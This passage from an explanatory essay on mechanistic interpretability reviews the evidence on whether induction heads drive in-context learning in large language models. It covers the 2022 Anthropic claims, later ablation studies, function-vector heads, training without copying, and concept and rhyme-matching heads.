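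Studying a head on a wide range of ordinary text can change its label. In the indirect object circuit, head 10.7 attends to the right name but lowers its logit, so the researchers called it a negative name mover and guessed that it helps the model hedge. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the same head across the whole training distribution and found that its main role is what they call copy suppression. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that token's logit. The earlier label was accurate for the indirect object sentences but described only one case of this behavior. Copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's impact.

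Ablation shows whether a model relies on a head, but a small effect doesn't prove that the head was doing nothing, because other heads can take over. *Interpretability in the Wild* found that removing all three main name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, since other heads began copying the right name instead.

Researchers also need to trace which later heads use a head's output. The copying score measures only a head's direct effect on the logits, so it could not have shown that heads 5.5 and 6.9 work through the S-inhibition heads, which researchers found by path patching.

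A good account of a circuit should predict when the model will fail. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause errors. When the researchers repeated the second name by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time. When the added sentence used the name that was already repeated, the model preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time. The researchers conceded that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

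## What follows for Anthropic's claims about larger models?

Variengien's distinction hardly weakens Anthropic's evidence that induction heads matter for in-context learning, but it does weaken the inference that large models use the two-head mechanism. Later experiments also narrow the claim, suggesting that induction heads contribute a lot when a model predicts repeated text but that other heads matter more when it learns a task from examples.

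### The 2022 claim and the evidence for it

Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that large models contain circuits with "the same or similar mechanism" as the induction heads in two-layer models, that these circuits can match and copy loosely, and that they do most of the in-context learning. This hypothesis is more specific than the claim that induction heads might account for most in-context learning.

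"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In trained models with more than one layer, the difference was about 0.4, which corresponds to giving the right token about 1.5 times as much probability. The paper covers 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and makes six arguments.

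| Argument | Evidence | Does it use the random-token test? |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Induction heads form early in training, in the same short window in which the loss difference grows from under 0.15 to about 0.4 | Yes, to find the heads |
| Architecture | One-layer models normally gain little in-context learning, but gain much more if each key can include the previous token's key, which makes a previous-token head unnecessary | Only as a check |
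| Ablation | Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduces in-context learning | Yes, to find the heads |
| Examples | Some heads in the largest model pass the test and also match abstract patterns | Yes |
| Mechanism | Researchers can read the mechanism from the weights of small models, and the same design could match more abstract features | No |
| Continuity | Small and large models give similar measurements, so the simplest explanation is that they share a mechanism | In part |

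Olsson and colleagues called their evidence strong and causal for small models without MLP layers, but medium and correlational for large models. They did not ablate their full-scale models and had only about 15 snapshots of each from training. They also worried about confounding, because an induction head needs heads in different layers to work together, and a model may learn many other such combinations at the same time. In a large model, these other combinations could together contribute more than the induction heads.

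Anthropic's examples include the translation heads that Variengien cited and a head that sorts short phrases. To test the second, the researchers wrote lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3". The number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same kind. It scored 0.94 on prefix matching and 0.69 on copying. The translation head scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying, and the researchers guessed that later layers process its output further. They called these examples anecdotal and wrote that they were "not yet able to prove mechanistically" that induction heads do this in general.

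### What the distinction weakens

The distinction in *Some common confusion about induction heads* matters most for the phrase "same or similar mechanism". Similar test scores don't show a shared mechanism, so they only weakly support the continuity argument. Olsson and colleagues even reported signs that some induction heads in GPT-2 use pointer arithmetic, although the researchers who traced heads 5.5 and 6.9 in GPT-2 small found no sign of it in those heads.

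The ablation results in small models still hold. If removing a head eliminates most of a model's in-context learning, the head matters however it works. But an ablation removes everything a head does, so it cannot show that the head contributes through induction. This limitation matters less in small models without MLP layers, where the researchers could also check the weights.

The term "in-context learning" is also ambiguous, which Variengien did not discuss. Many researchers use it for few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues explained that they were measuring something broader, and said the two are correlated on average. Yet the loss difference they measured was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. The large models gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before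 the measure starts.

A model can even raise its score by predicting early tokens badly. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary model of 3 billion parameters with a looped one, which runs the same block of layers twice. The looped model's loss fell further between early and late tokens, but at the end of the text it was still higher than the ordinary model's.

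### Predicting repeated sequences

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct later support for the claim in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*. In one task, they arranged eight random tokens in four different orders and repeated each of these four lists eight times in a shuffled sequence. The same token can have a different successor in each list, so predicting the next token requires identifying the current list.

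They found the induction heads of three Qwen2.5 models with the random-token test and set those heads' outputs to zero. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then predicted no better than chance. The 3-billion-parameter model still did better than chance, but much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect.

Saanum and colleagues use "in-context learning" to mean predicting later tokens better as more of the sequence arrives, which is closer to the 2022 measure than to few-shot learning. Their sequences are also very similar to those in the test that selected the heads, since both consist of repeated random tokens, so these heads were likely to matter. The result isn't circular, though, because the test measures only attention, and an exact copy never requires a head to choose between several successors.

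The researchers tested ordinary English only by checking where heads attend. One of their 32 prompts mentions San Antonio and San Francisco, then gives a clue that the next "San" should be followed by "Antonio". An induction head in a late layer attended more to the right continuation than to the wrong one, while one in an early layer attended about equally to both. This doesn't show how much the model relies on either head in such sentences.

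Another of their experiments tests the mechanism. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, head 13.4 attends to the previous token, and head 14.3, in the next layer, is an induction head. If these two heads formed the minimal circuit, removing 13.4 should stop 14.3 from finding successors. Instead, 14.3 still mostly attended to successors of the current token but almost completely lost its ability to choose the right one. Other heads may have supplied the basic match, so the result doesn't rule out K-composition. But Chan wanted mechanistic definitions because they allow predictions like this, and the prediction from the simplest version was wrong about which ability 14.3 would lose.

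Even when a model needs its induction heads for copying, it may need other components too. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in Pythia-70M, a small open model, removing the top induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, and removing the MLP layer at the same depth lowered it by 2.16.

### Learning a task from examples

Few-shot learning is a harder test of the broad claim. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that removing the 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B with the highest prefix-matching scores substantially reduced accuracy on few-shot pattern-recognition tasks. Removing 3% of heads at random reduced it much less.

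Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argue that function-vector heads produce the effects that such results attribute to induction heads. A function-vector head carries a representation of the task. To find these heads, researchers average a head's output over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving antonyms. They then shuffle the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task, replace the head's output with the average, and measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer.

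Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including GPT-2 small. The top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the scores are correlated, and function-vector heads typically have higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads. Removing many induction heads therefore also removes some function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task.

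To separate the effects, the researchers removed induction heads but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. On 19 few-shot tasks, models with more than a billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as they did from removing random heads. When they instead removed function-vector heads and spared the top induction heads, accuracy still fell significantly. On the 2022 measure, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew.

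This is good evidence that literal induction heads are not the main source of few-shot learning in these models. But the experiment leaves intact the heads that score high on both measures, and these might contribute through either function. Induction may also matter during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had high induction scores first, so Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

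How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how researchers build it. Kapl and colleagues measured in-context learning by few-shot tasks and by the loss on later tokens. On both measures, removing the heads with the highest induction scores did more harm to looped models, and to models that started shallow and grew by duplicating layers, than to ordinary ones. Function-vector heads remained important.

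### Training a model with less reason to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, tested whether models need to learn induction first. They trained two models with a billion parameters each on 40 billion tokens. For one of them, HAPAX, they ignored the loss on any token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the same text. These tokens, 31.7% of the total, stayed in HAPAX's input, but it was not trained to predict them.

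HAPAX's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Among few-shot tasks whose answer appears in the prompt, 24 showed a significant difference, and HAPAX did worse on 23 of them. The researchers were more interested in tasks whose answer isn't in the prompt, such as answering "Cairo" for Egypt after examples that pair Greece with Athens and China with Beijing. Of these, 21 showed a significant difference, and HAPAX did better on 13.

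The results varied a lot between tasks. HAPAX named the right capital 42.3% of the time, against 29.6% for the ordinary model, but classified sentiment correctly only 15.8% of the time, against 64.1%. Sentiment tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples, and the ordinary model can benefit from copying it. When the researchers used only examples that did not contain the right answer, HAPAX did better on 24 of 25 tasks.

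Şahin and colleagues also applied the 2022 measure. HAPAX's score dropped sharply, to below zero. But when they used only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token, HAPAX scored slightly higher than the ordinary model. This suggests that the 2022 measure mostly reflects copying repeated phrases. If so, we should expect the measure to rise when induction heads form, and the timing argument provides little evidence about few-shot learning.

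HAPAX kept some induction heads. Its ten highest prefix-matching scores averaged 40%, compared with 61% in the ordinary model, and one head scored close to 100%. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn these tasks with much less copying, but not that it can learn them with none. A stricter version, which ignored the loss on 52.5% of tokens because it also excluded near-matches, did worse than the ordinary model on 18 of 24 tasks. That could mean that looser copying helps, or that the model had too little to learn from.

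Six of HAPAX's ten highest-scoring heads lowered the probability of the correct token, so they fail the copying half of the behavioural definition. Olsson and colleagues had seen a few such heads in their larger models too. Later studies that rank heads by prefix matching alone may therefore count some heads as induction heads when they work against induction.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

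The 2022 hypothesis was about loose matching, so evidence about literal copying tests only part of it. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy whole words instead of single tokens. Their example is "waxwing", which the tokeniser splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". If a head's output just before "w" already makes "ax" more likely as the token after next, the head is probably copying the whole word. They call such heads "concept induction heads" and use "token induction heads" for those that copy the next random token.

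They then tested four models by giving them a list of ten words and the start of a second list to complete. With its token heads removed, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense tokens, but its ability to translate words and produce synonyms and antonyms was largely intact. Removing the concept heads had the opposite effect. The model could still copy lists of English words with either kind of head removed, presumably because either kind is enough. The results were similar in two other models and less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

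With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences it was supposed to copy. It turned "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines" and left out "not without pleasure".

A reader asked Variengien about induction-like heads that the test might miss, and concept heads are a partial answer. They attend to the end of the next word, while the random-token test measures attention to the next token. Some concept heads in Llama-2-7B had prefix-matching scores of up to 0.20, well below those of the token heads. Selecting the heads with the highest scores would therefore miss many of those that matter most for translation, even though Olsson and colleagues found a translation head that scored 0.85.

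### Matching by sound in Claude Haiku 3.5

The induction score that Luger and colleagues calculated on ordinary text also misses looser matches. In Claude Haiku 3.5, heads in early layers often copied literally, while heads in middle layers did looser induction. This order may not hold generally, since Feucht and colleagues found concept heads mostly in early-middle layers and token heads more often in late ones.

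Luger and colleagues studied a looser form of induction in the head that matches "gleam" with "dream". They broke the head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the current position and one at the earlier position. In literal induction, the main pair would be "the current token is X" and "this token comes after X". In this head, it was an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a line break after an "ee" sound.

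They broke down the head's output in the same way. The main feature at the attended position was "the current token is a line break", and it made the model predict a line break. The matching step is looser than in the 2021 design but keeps part of it, because the key describes what came before the attended token. The researchers did not trace which earlier head put that information there, so the example doesn't establish the full two-head mechanism.

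Other heads in the model match words across languages, pairs of antonyms, or the first items of two lists. When the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question, another head attends to content the model has marked as relevant and copies it. Luger and colleagues compare this copying to induction, but they are unsure whether the head has only one function.

These findings make it more plausible that induction is a general pattern in large models, as Olsson and colleagues suspected. But the looser the match is allowed to be, the less the term "induction" helps predict what a head will do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the core principle as unchanged in larger models and defines it as retrieving tokens "based on repeated subsequence matches". That definition excludes the rhyming head. A definition that covers every head that looks something up and copies it would include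 the multiple-choice head too, and would make it much harder to refute the claim that induction explains most in-context learning.

The same problem limits the evidence against the broad claim. Yin and Steinhardt identified induction heads by exact repetition, as did Şahin and colleagues, so their results are evidence against literal copying as the main source of few-shot learning, but weaker evidence against looser forms. In both Llama models that Feucht and colleagues studied, the strongest concept head was also the strongest function-vector head, but the two roles still seem to differ. When the researchers moved the outputs of concept heads from one translation prompt to another, Llama-2-7B translated a different word into the same language. When they moved the outputs of function-vector heads, it translated the same word into a different language.
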